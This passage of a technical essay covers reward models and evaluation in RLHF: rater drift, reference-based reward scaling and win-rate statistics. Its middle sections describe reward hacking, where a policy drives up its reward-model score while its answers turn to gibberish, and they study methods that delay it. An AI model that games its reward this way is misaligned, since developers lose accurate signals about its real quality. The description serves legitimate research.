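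Researchers' standards can drift too. Researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. A few hundred comparisons that researchers had discussed and settled would be a better standard than their new judgments in every batch, because the saved judgments would stay the same.

### Rescoring old essays

Testing programs already check exam raters this way. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* describes rater drift as a change in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria. To control drift, testing programs have raters score calibration sets, which are meant to show whether they understand the criteria at every point of the scale. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* recommends checking accuracy with "validity responses", answers that already have an agreed score. These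 have a correct score to compare against, unlike frozen pairs, so they show which raters are wrong and whether they are too harsh or too lenient.

When a test reuses a question from an earlier year, the testing program can also ask the new raters to rescore some of the old responses. This is called trend scoring, and it has a problem that applies equally to preference data. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example with scores of 1 and 2. Among the responses first scored 1, and also among those first scored 2, the new raters give half a 1 and half a 2.

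If the program picks 50 papers that originally scored 1 and 50 that scored 2, the average is 1.5 both times and there seems to be no drift. If it picks 10 that scored 1 and 90 that scored 2, the average drops from 1.9 to 1.5, and the new raters look harsh. If it picks 80 that scored 1 and 20 that scored 2, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same raters look lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this problem by analyzing each original score separately and comparing the new scores with a second set of scores from the first occasion.

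A developer makes the same mistake by building a frozen set from comparisons that the reference won, because each win was partly luck. If labelers agree with one another 72% of the time, the reference will win only about 72% of the set when other people judge it, even if nobody's standards have changed. The developer should choose the items at random or before anyone has judged them.

Testing programs sometimes correct for drift as well as detect it. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the US testing nonprofit NCIEA, describes adjusting scores after different raters have rescored a representative sample. Chen and colleagues tried something similar on the Arena. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average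 trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This worked because the drift was much the same for all models. Drift in what labelers prefer may affect each pair differently, in which case no single correction would work for all of them.

### The hidden reference in listening tests

Audio engineers use a reference recording to screen listeners. In a MUSHRA test ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"), a listener hears an original recording and then rates several unlabeled clips from 0 to 100. The clips include versions produced by the systems under test, the original again, and at least two deliberately degraded copies, called anchors. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the standard for these tests, excludes anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of items.

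The rule makes sense for audio compression, the kind of problem MUSHRA was meant for. A compressed file can at best sound like the original, so a listener who keeps marking the original down is probably careless or can't hear the difference. According to the standard, the method is for systems with significant impairments, and the results may be invalid if most of those systems score between 80 and 100.

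Synthetic speech can be better than a human recording. The recording is only one way to read a sentence, and a listener may sincerely prefer how a synthetic voice reads it. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 492 Hindi and Tamil listeners. In blind comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, Tamil listeners preferred the best synthetic voice to the recording by 0.24. In the MUSHRA test, the same voice scored 71 and the recording 85. When the team applied stricter cutoffs for excluding listeners, which removed people who had a low opinion of the recording, the recording's score went up and the synthetic voices' scores went down, although the ranking stayed the same.

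Varadhan and his coauthors think listeners were also matching each clip to the labeled original instead of judging how natural it sounded. When they ran the test with the hidden recording but without the labeled one, the gap shrank from 14 points to 2 in Tamil and from about 17 to 8 in Hindi.

By 2025, commercial voices had made the rule's premise hard to defend. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found that a professional actor's recordings averaged 75 in a MUSHRA test, while the commercial systems PlayHT averaged 85 and ElevenLabs 80. A rule that excludes listeners for rating the recording below 90 would therefore exclude listeners with typical opinions.

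Versions of the rule are still in use. *Ready to Speak* (2026) excludes listeners who rate the hidden reference below 80 on more than 20% of trials. The reference is itself synthetic speech, reading the answer the researchers consider best, and listeners are instructed to rate it near 100. The rule therefore checks whether listeners are following the instructions, but it can't show whether they agree that the answer is best.

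In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) use a more forgiving rule. They exclude listeners who too often rate the degraded anchor above the hidden reference, or who give everything except the anchor the same score. A listener can prefer a synthetic voice to the recording and still pass, although the training round requires ranking the reference highest. When the team repeated its tests several months later, the average scores for individual clips correlated at 0.98 on one crowdsourcing site and 0.99 on the other. This is good evidence that listeners' standards stayed stable over those months, at least in how they ranked the clips.

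Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, note that in listening tests, too, what people call excellent changes as they hear better systems, and that listeners tend to spread their ratings over whatever range of quality a test contains. They therefore present one system at a time, always with the same reference and anchor, and rescale later rounds so that those two keep their original scores. The choice of anchor can still reverse a ranking, as when one audio codec scored below another with a low-quality anchor and above it with a better one.

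The equivalent of the MUSHRA rule for preference data would be to dismiss labelers who often choose the baseline over the human answer. That would punish some of them for an honest preference. It would also undermine the frozen-pair check, because removing the labelers whose choices had shifted the rate could make it appear steady.

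## Using references to set the zero of the reward scale

Since the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score gaps, it leaves the zero of the scale open. Let $C(x)$ be any quantity that depends only on the prompt. Then

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+C(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+C(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

More comparisons wouldn't pin down $C(x)$, because labelers always compare two answers to the same prompt and it cancels each time.

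When statisticians rank players with the Bradley-Terry formula, they can add the same constant to every player's score without changing the predictions. They can fix that constant by giving one player a score of zero, much as a leaderboard can pin its scale to one model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this theory back to the 1950s and points out that it doesn't carry over directly to reward models, where a single network scores the answers to every prompt. In a reward model, each prompt has its own free constant.

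Comparisons don't set the zero of a reward model's scale, so it depends on the model's initialization and training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the 2020 summarization project with open models and trained each reward model with four random seeds. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on the validation summaries was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. The comparisons constrained the spread of scores within a run more tightly, which was about 1.4 and varied by only 0.2 between seeds.

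### One shift for all prompts

Stiennon and colleagues removed the arbitrary offset at the end of reward-model training. They shifted all scores by one number so that the human references averaged zero:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i,y_{\text{ref},i})$$

Huang and colleagues set the zero of the reward scale by scoring every reference in the fine-tuning dataset and using the average to set the bias of the network's last layer. Comparison data can't determine this bias because it cancels in every comparison.

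OpenAI also set the zero this way for InstructGPT, using its contractors' demonstrations instead of the TL;DRs. The InstructGPT labelers apparently ranked only model samples, so the reward model scored the demonstrations without having trained on any comparisons that included them. Its zero was therefore an extrapolation, whereas nearly half the training comparisons in the 2020 project had included a reference.

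In theory the shift does nothing to the policy. With the penalty of strength $\beta$ on moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the optimum doesn't change. This holds even if the constant differs between prompts.

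In practice, the algorithm has only a few sampled answers per prompt, and if a prompt has a high constant, even its poor answers get high rewards. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the 2020 project used, a second network called a critic learns to predict the reward, and the policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that recent projects often drop the critic and compare several answers to the same prompt, which cancels the constant exactly. A developer who does this has even less need for a global shift.

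The shift does matter when someone puts a fixed score on the scale. OpenAI's released summarizer always finished its summaries within 48 tokens, and Huang and colleagues suspect this was because any summary without an end marker got a fixed score of −1. That score would be a six-point penalty for not finishing if complete summaries averaged 5, but a four-point bonus if they averaged −5. With the references at zero, −1 is at least a sensibly low score, since a summary with that score would beat an average reference about 27% of the time if the prompts' own constants were equal.

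### What the shift leaves open

They needn't be equal. One of the posts that Huang and colleagues print is by a 22-year-old who lives with his girlfriend of five years and has fallen for a friend. His own TL;DR begins "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it". The table gives their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores for five answers, with the gap to the reference and the win probability calculated from it:

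| Answer | Score | Score minus the reference's | Modeled chance of beating the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | −6.72 | −5.06 | 0.6% |
| Supervised model | −3.42 | −1.76 | 15% |
| Human reference | −1.66 | 0 | 50% |
| Direct preference optimization | 1.35 | 3.01 | 95% |
| PPO | 2.87 | 4.53 | 99% |

The references average zero over the dataset, but this one scores −1.66. It may be a worse summary than most, or the reward model may give low scores to every summary of this post. We can't tell which from the scores. But the fixed score of −1 would work badly here, because an unfinished summary would score higher than both the supervised model's complete summary and the man's own.

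A global shift is enough for comparing averages. If the policy and the references answer the same posts, each post's constant appears in both averages and cancels, so an average policy score of 0.5 is an average lead of 0.5. However, the average lead doesn't determine the win rate. A policy that leads by 4 on half the posts and trails by 3 on the other half has an average lead of 0.5. Applying the formula to that average gives a win rate of 62%, but applying it to each post and averaging the results gives 51%.

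Comparisons between different sets of posts are less reliable. The TL;DRs that OpenAI kept and those it filtered out belong to different posts, so the 1.6 to 1 odds in favor of a kept one hold only if the constants have the same average in both groups.

The constants also cause trouble for developers who score each answer with several reward models and, as a precaution, use the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the lowest score means nothing if each model has its own constant for the prompt, because it may just come from the model with the lowest constant. The paper's remedy needs no human answers. It adds a small penalty during reward-model training on the square of the sum of the two compared answers' scores, which pulls the zero toward the midpoint of each pair. Zero then means "about as good as the answers in the training comparisons", so its meaning shifts whenever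 a developer adds samples from a better policy.

### Subtracting the reference's own score

With a human answer for every prompt, a developer can remove every constant at once by subtracting the reference's score prompt by prompt:

$$s(x,y)=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

$C(x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. Every reference now scores exactly zero, and $s$ is the modeled log-odds that the answer beats it. Putting $s$ through the sigmoid gives the probability itself:

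$$\sigma\big(s(x,y)\big)=P(y\text{ beats }y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, another reproduction of the 2020 project, presents subtracting the reference's score as its normalization step and describes it in Stiennon and colleagues' words about a mean score of zero. This subtraction is easy to confuse with Stiennon and colleagues' step because both give the references a mean score of zero, but only the subtraction sets each reference's score to zero.

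Subtraction alone shouldn't change the best policy, for the reason given above. The sigmoid does change it, because it shrinks some gaps more than others. Which gaps shrink most depends on where zero is, so the zero has to be meaningful. Two papers have worked this out in detail, and neither used human-written references.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by calling an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference. They want a policy that writes what the starting model would write, reweighted by the chance that it's good:

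$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Penalized training on a reward $u$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. The two expressions match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, so the reward should be $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$.

Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\beta=1$, training on raw scores makes the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's about ten times what it was in the starting model. Training on the transformed reward raises that ratio by only 1%. If the reference is already good, few people would notice the difference between these answers, and a reward model probably can't reliably detect it.

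For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used a score as the reference instead of a text. They drew 64 answers per prompt from the supervised model and set $r_{\text{ref}}$ to the estimated 85th percentile of its scores. For harmlessness, they used variations on the canned refusal "I can't answer that". Policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on raw scores under both automatic judges, at every distance from the starting model. Their answers also had fewer of the features that reward models tend to overrate, such as list formatting and advice to see a therapist.

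The transformation also helps when answers have to meet two standards. An answer that beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each has the same total raw score as an answer that beats one 45% of the time and the other 99% of the time. After the transformation, training favors the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

When the two steps were tested separately, centering without the log-sigmoid changed nothing. The log-sigmoid without centering, which amounts to using a reference score of zero for every prompt, made the policy worse than training on raw scores. Shifting all scores by the average human reference score would make that zero less arbitrary, but every prompt would still have the same threshold, so it's probably not a safe basis for a sigmoid.

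Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the win probability, without its logarithm, as the reward. They call this method Preference as Reward. Their references are also machine-written. They draw ten samples per prompt from the supervised model and average the win probabilities, though one sample worked about as well as ten. An uncentered sigmoid did much worse than even the one-sample version, so where the zero was set mattered here too.

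Preference as Reward was meant to stop reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. For example, when asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy trained on raw scores began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, with a language model as judge and an adjustment for length, that policy's win rate against the supervised model was 0.1%, compared with 70.8% for Preference as Reward and 47.6% for the log-sigmoid method of Wang and colleagues.

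It would be wrong to read 0.1% against 70.8% as the value of a reference, however.

Rescaling the raw scores to lie between their running minimum and maximum, which requires no reference, reached 67.0%, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the reward within bounds. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was also very weak, and Fu and colleagues' tests show that a stronger one reduces reward hacking. In a second pass through the data, however, the win rate of the reference-based method, Preference as Reward, stayed fairly stable, while that of the rescaled reward declined.

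Two of the researchers also judged 200 answers from various stages of training on a second dataset. Counting ties as half a win, one preferred the trained policy to the supervised model 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the language-model judge's 68.5%.

### Saturation

With a sigmoid reward, a small improvement in the raw score increases the policy's reward by $p(1-p)$ times that improvement, where $p$ is the modeled chance of beating the reference. The factor is $1-p$ for the log-sigmoid and 1 for the raw score itself.

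| Lead over the reference | Chance of winning | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards flatten out in the same way when a response scores far above the reference. When it scores far below, the log-sigmoid's gradient stays near its maximum, while the sigmoid's gradient is close to zero.

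The flattening at the top can be useful because it weakens the incentive to extend a large lead. A policy with a large lead is usually writing text unlike anything the labelers compared, and a reward model's scores are least trustworthy on such text. Fu and colleagues found that the modeled win probability tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and then became less reliable. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. The incentive therefore weakens gradually and rather late, so the penalty for leaving the starting model is still needed.

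This flattening also discards information. An answer may score 4 points above the reference because it is excellent or because it exploits a flaw in the reward model, and the sigmoid flattens the reward equally in both cases. At that lead, a further improvement adds 7% as much reward as it would at the reference's level. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't shrink with these gains, so it increasingly limits how far the policy moves. Wang and colleagues had to weaken the penalty before policies trained on transformed rewards moved as far as those trained on raw rewards.

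The right reading depends on whether the reward model can still recognize better answers once they score far above the reference. The reward model in Fu and colleagues' main experiment picked the preferred answer only about 70% of the time, so slowing the reward's growth made sense. They acknowledge that their method did little to improve the best win rate reached during training, and that how fast the reward should saturate is still an open question. The method mainly allows more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

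The training algorithm matters too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by their standard deviation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% late in training, while the sigmoid version ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. (Ties count as half a win in these figures.) Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid helps less under GRPO because GRPO has no critic to stabilize. Dividing by the standard deviation is probably another reason. If all the answers in a group score 4 to 4.5 above the reference, the sigmoid squeezes their rewards together, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation spreads them out again.

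Later work has the same limits. *Echo-N1* (2025) rewarded a policy with its modeled chance of beating a fixed, highly rated answer from a preference dataset. This delayed reward hacking from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000 but didn't prevent it. The baseline used unscaled scores, so the delay could have come from the reference or from bounding the reward. *RRC* (2026) has a language model compare each answer with a few anchors and counts how many it beats. The anchors come from a model, and once an answer beats them all, further improvement doesn't raise its score.

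Human references would change where training starts on these curves. The policy begins as a copy of the supervised model, so using that model's samples as references puts the initial lead near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. If a human answer is far better than the policy's first attempts, the plain sigmoid gives the policy little to learn from, and the log-sigmoid is safer. If it's far worse, both rewards are nearly flat from the start. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good, achievable for the model, and in the range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful.

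Scraped TL;DRs will meet those conditions only on some posts. If the reward model gives a low score to the misleading TL;DR about the first date, any accurate summary will score far above it, and the policy will have little incentive to improve on that post. This is fine if the policy only needs to beat the author's TL;DR, but it wastes a training example if the aim is a good summary.

### One scale for two kinds of comparison

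Reading $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ as a win probability assumes that a reward gap of 1 implies the same win probability between a human answer and a model's as between two samples from one policy. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison learns a single scale from them. Bakshi and colleagues had found that Arena votes between related models were more one-sided than the models' scores imply. They checked the assumption on the human judgments from the 2020 project, using the full public release, which includes later batches meant mainly for evaluation. After exclusions, it contained 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 posts, far more than the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI announced.

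Their model gives each summary a quality $u$ and each kind of pair a multiplier $k$:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\big(k\,(u_a-u_b)\big)$$

The statistical model also allows for labelers who are more or less decisive and for a habit of favoring the first summary shown. Setting the average quality of the human references to zero fixes the zero of the scale, and setting $k=1$ for pairs of a human and a model summary fixes the unit. Each summary's quality can differ from its source's average, so a policy with unusually variable samples doesn't automatically get a larger multiplier.

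For two samples from the same policy, $k$ was 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24). A gap that gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning in a human-against-model pair would give it a 76% chance in an on-policy pair. If that's right, a reward model that learned its scale from on-policy pairs would exaggerate gaps to the references. It would predict a 91% chance of beating the reference when the true chance is 88%, and the sigmoid would flatten a little too early.

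Several checks cast doubt on this result, though. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted the training and validation parts separately, the multipliers were 1.02 and 1.08. Both were below the combined estimate, and both intervals included 1. Among pairs of model summaries, more similar texts had smaller multipliers, the opposite of the pattern in the Arena. Labelers were also less confident about on-policy pairs than the quality gaps would suggest. With a more precise simulation, the on-policy multiplier stayed at 1.16 but the one for unrelated models rose from 1.04 to 1.15, so on-policy pairs no longer stood out from other model pairs. When the team tested the method on simulated data with known multipliers, its errors were up to about half the size of the effect it was meant to detect.

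Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive, which seems fair. They committed to the model and main outcome before seeing any results, so they didn't go looking for the 1.17, but it's too fragile to justify a correction. A single scale remains a reasonable working assumption for data like these. Developers can test it on their own held-out labels by checking whether answers with a modeled 80% chance of beating the reference win 80% of the time, then doing the same for on-policy pairs. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of calibration check, but they pooled all the pairs, so it can't reveal a difference between reference pairs and on-policy pairs.

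## How to test whether a model beats its human references

The standard measure is the model's win rate against the references. If judges have to pick a winner, a model exactly as good as its references wins 50% of the time. If judges can also call a tie, developers have to decide how to count ties, and that decision can move the model's win rate from below 50% to well above it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three different scores for each model on the GDPval test of office work. Two of them are enough to work out the wins, ties and losses. The table adds two more ways of counting and an invented model with 30 wins, 30 ties and 40 losses:

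| Way of counting | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 30% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 60% |
| Tie counts as half a win | 37.2% | 60.4% | 45% |
| Ties dropped | 36.7% | 63.1% | 43% |
| OpenAI's "no ties" score | 37.1% | 61.0% | – |

GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of its comparisons with experts' work, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. It was clearly ahead, but anyone who saw only the 49.8% in the first row would think it had just missed parity. The invented model loses more often than it wins and still gets 60% on wins or ties. On both measures, the score that indicates parity depends on how common ties are. With 21.1% ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would get about 39% on clear wins and 61% on wins or ties.

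If a tie counts as half a win, a model that is level with its references scores 50%, however many ties there are. The same is true if ties are dropped, but that exaggerates small leads when ties are common, since one win and 99 ties would score 100%. *Joules-to-GDP* counts a tie as a success, which suits the question of whether a model's work could replace an expert's, but not whether it is better. Counting ties as successes can also inflate progress. GPT-5 tied only 3.3% of its comparisons and GPT-5.2 tied more often, so the rate of wins or ties rose by 32 points between them, while the rate of clear wins rose by 14.

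The Bradley-Terry formula has no room for ties, but statisticians have extended it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a version from 1967 by Rao and Kupper, in which a judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. Let $a$ be the odds that the model beats the reference when judges can't call a tie, and let $\nu \geq 1$ represent the threshold. Then

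$$P(\text{win})=\frac{a}{a+\nu},\qquad P(\text{loss})=\frac{1}{1+\nu a}$$

and the remaining probability goes to ties. Solving these for GPT-5.2's wins and losses gives $a=1.55$, or a 60.9% chance of winning if ties aren't allowed. The same calculation gives 37.1% for GPT-5. Both are within 0.1 points of OpenAI's "no ties" scores, which presumably come from making graders choose. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls the half-win rule a heuristic and prefers a model with an explicit tie outcome, but for these results the two approaches differ by only about half a point.

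### Judgments that share a prompt

Evaluators often collect several judgments per prompt. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each sample, for 1,980 judgments per model. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from 45.4% to 49.8%, and we could conclude that the human references win more than half the time.

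They aren't independent. If the expert's work on a task is weak, all nine judgments of that task will tend to favor the model. With $n$ prompts, $m$ judgments per prompt and an average correlation $\rho$ between judgments of the same prompt, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}$$

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 if wins and losses are equally common and the graders saw the same sample. The correlation would presumably be lower for different samples. With $\rho=0.3$, the bracket equals 3.4 and the interval widens to 43.5–51.7%, which includes 50%.

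Hiring more graders would do little to narrow the margin of error. Unlimited judgments of the same 220 tasks would reduce it only from 4.1 points to 3.6, whereas doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 2.9.

Developers can estimate how much the win rate varies without knowing $\rho$. They can draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all of each prompt's judgments, recompute the win rate, and repeat this thousands of times. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, does this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, and it reports that Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In the GDPval example, treating the judgments as independent makes the standard error 46% too small.

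Judgments by the same person are related too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analyzes 10,920 judgments of literary excerpts made by 544 readers, only 28 of them trained writers. It therefore clusters its standard errors by reader. Even if those 28 writers had read more excerpts, the study would still reflect the tastes of only 28 experts.

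When two models are compared against the same references, taking the difference between their results on each prompt is better than comparing their separate averages. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis for model evaluations generally. A poor reference raises both models' results, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to larger groups of models, where testing every pair makes false positives likely. The seven models in the GDPval paper form 21 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average if all seven were equally good.

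### The 2020 summarization result

Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarizers on held-out posts, excluding 1,913 posts they had used to choose between models. Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human references 61% of the time.

A supervised model with ten times as many parameters was preferred only 43% of the time, so feedback training improved the preference rate more than a tenfold increase in size did. The team describes these as raw preference rates and doesn't mention ties, although it excluded judgments of indifference when it calculated how often labelers agreed.

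Labelers agreed with one another on 73% of these comparisons, and their disagreement pulls win rates toward 50%. If, as before, one summary in each pair really is better and every labeler picks it with the same probability, 73% agreement puts that probability at about 84%. Even a model that wrote the better summary on every post would then win only about 84% of comparisons. On the same assumption, the feedback model, which won 61% of comparisons, wrote the better summary on about 66% of posts, and the large supervised model, which won 43%, wrote the better one on about 40%.

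A win rate also doesn't measure whether either summary was good, so the team had labelers rate summaries on a seven-point scale. The larger, 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for a supervised model of the same size.

### Controlling for length

The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, and labelers tended to prefer longer ones. To estimate how the models would do at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues used a logistic regression:

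1. They recorded, for every comparison, which source wrote each summary, how long each summary was and which one the labeler chose.
2. They fitted a model that predicts the choice from the two sources and the logarithm of the length ratio. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the strength of a source and $\gamma$ for the effect of length,

$$\log\frac{P(a\text{ beats }b)}{P(b\text{ beats }a)}=\theta_a-\theta_b+\gamma\log\frac{\text{length}_a}{\text{length}_b}$$

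3. They set the length ratio to 1, so that its logarithm is zero, and read off the predicted win rate, $\sigma(\theta_{\text{model}}-\theta_{\text{ref}})$.

This lowered the feedback models' win rates by about five points and left the 6.7B model at about 65%, so its raw rate was about 70%. The drop is 0.23 in log-odds. If the model's summaries were, say, 20% longer than the references, $\gamma$ would be about 1.25, and doubling a summary's length would multiply its odds of winning by 2.4.

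Whether 65% or 70% is the fairer number depends on why people liked the longer summaries. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and the feedback models improved most over the supervised ones in coverage, so removing the effect of length removes some of that real improvement. But the reward model was also biased toward length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias probably caused some of the extra length.

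The regression also needs summaries of similar lengths from both sources, which is one reason the team kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens. In its news results, the lengths differed widely. The 6.7B feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25 out of 7, while the references averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54. Among the model's summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.87 more points. Extending that trend to 314 characters would give the model about 6.5, far above the references, but that length is more than four standard deviations above the model's average. The team reasonably expected longer summaries to score higher, but these data can't show by how much.

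### Which human the model beat

Beating a human reference can mean little, as the same news data show. T5, a Google model fine-tuned on the CNN/DailyMail highlights, scored higher than the references (5.92 against 5.54) but lower than a summary made by copying the article's first three sentences (6.23).

Length explains much, but not all, of the extract's lead. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the three sentences would score 5.68 if they were as short as the references. The flawed highlights that their audit found also contribute to it. Without the 20 comparisons in which labelers favored the extract by three points or more, the references' relative score would have been about half a point higher, which is most of the gap. Labelers favored the reference by a similar margin in only seven of the 143 comparisons.

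A developer who can choose the human reference should decide whether the model needs to match a typical person, an expert or the best of several people. If a model and three people are all equally good, the model's answer will beat any one person's half the time but the best of the three only a quarter of the time. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) took 50 requests for advice on Reddit and used two human answers to each, the top-voted one and one at the 90th percentile. Experts rated these and two models' answers without knowing the sources.

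The result also depends on who judges. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, when models imitated famous authors from a prompt alone, trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, while general readers preferred the models' excerpts. Pooling the two groups into a single win rate would have hidden this disagreement.

A win rate also depends on the model's instructions and tools, and on how much knowledge and time the human experts had. On the 220 GDPval tasks with public files, experts reported taking 404 minutes on average. They had based the tasks on their own past work, so they knew the background, while the models had only the prompt and files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the context. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly raised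 its win rate by five points.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, how much time they had and which tools they could use. It also asks for any important differences between the human and AI tests. These details would be just as useful when reporting a model's win rate against human references.

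Even with a well-chosen human, a win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These reviewers most often judged GPT-5's work usable but not as good as the original expert's. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings (catastrophic in about 3%) and better than the expert's in 23%.

### What judges know about authorship

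Judges may prefer a text because they believe a person wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested this with 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each of the 30 styles, and 556 people chose which version matched the style better. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct ones and some saw them swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version:

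| Labels | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Human judges preferred GPT-4's texts when there were no labels, but slightly preferred the human-written ones when the same texts were correctly labeled. The labels influenced AI judges far more, which is a good reason to hide authorship from them too. Queneau's reputation may partly explain the result with human judges, because the label on the human-written texts named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found the same pattern, but only with AI judges.

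Other experiments have found anything from a sizable effect to none:

- In *Human or machine?*, participants gave translations 12.35 points out of 15 when the label said AI and 13.67 when it said human.
- In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points on a five-point scale compared with a human label.
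- In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 people read texts with an AI label or no source. Trust was slightly lower with the label (5.21 against 5.38), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), correct labels had a significant overall effect on only one quality, how well the advice fitted the person's situation.

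*Know Your Author* (2026) found that authorship labels had no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction. The average rating was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. But with about 250 readers split across three groups, the gap between the human and AI labels is uncertain by roughly 0.4 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest penalty for the AI label.

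In the Queneau experiment, correct authorship labels caused a seven-point shift among human judges, which is enough to reverse a close result. Developers should therefore hide authorship from judges and be cautious about win rates near 50%.

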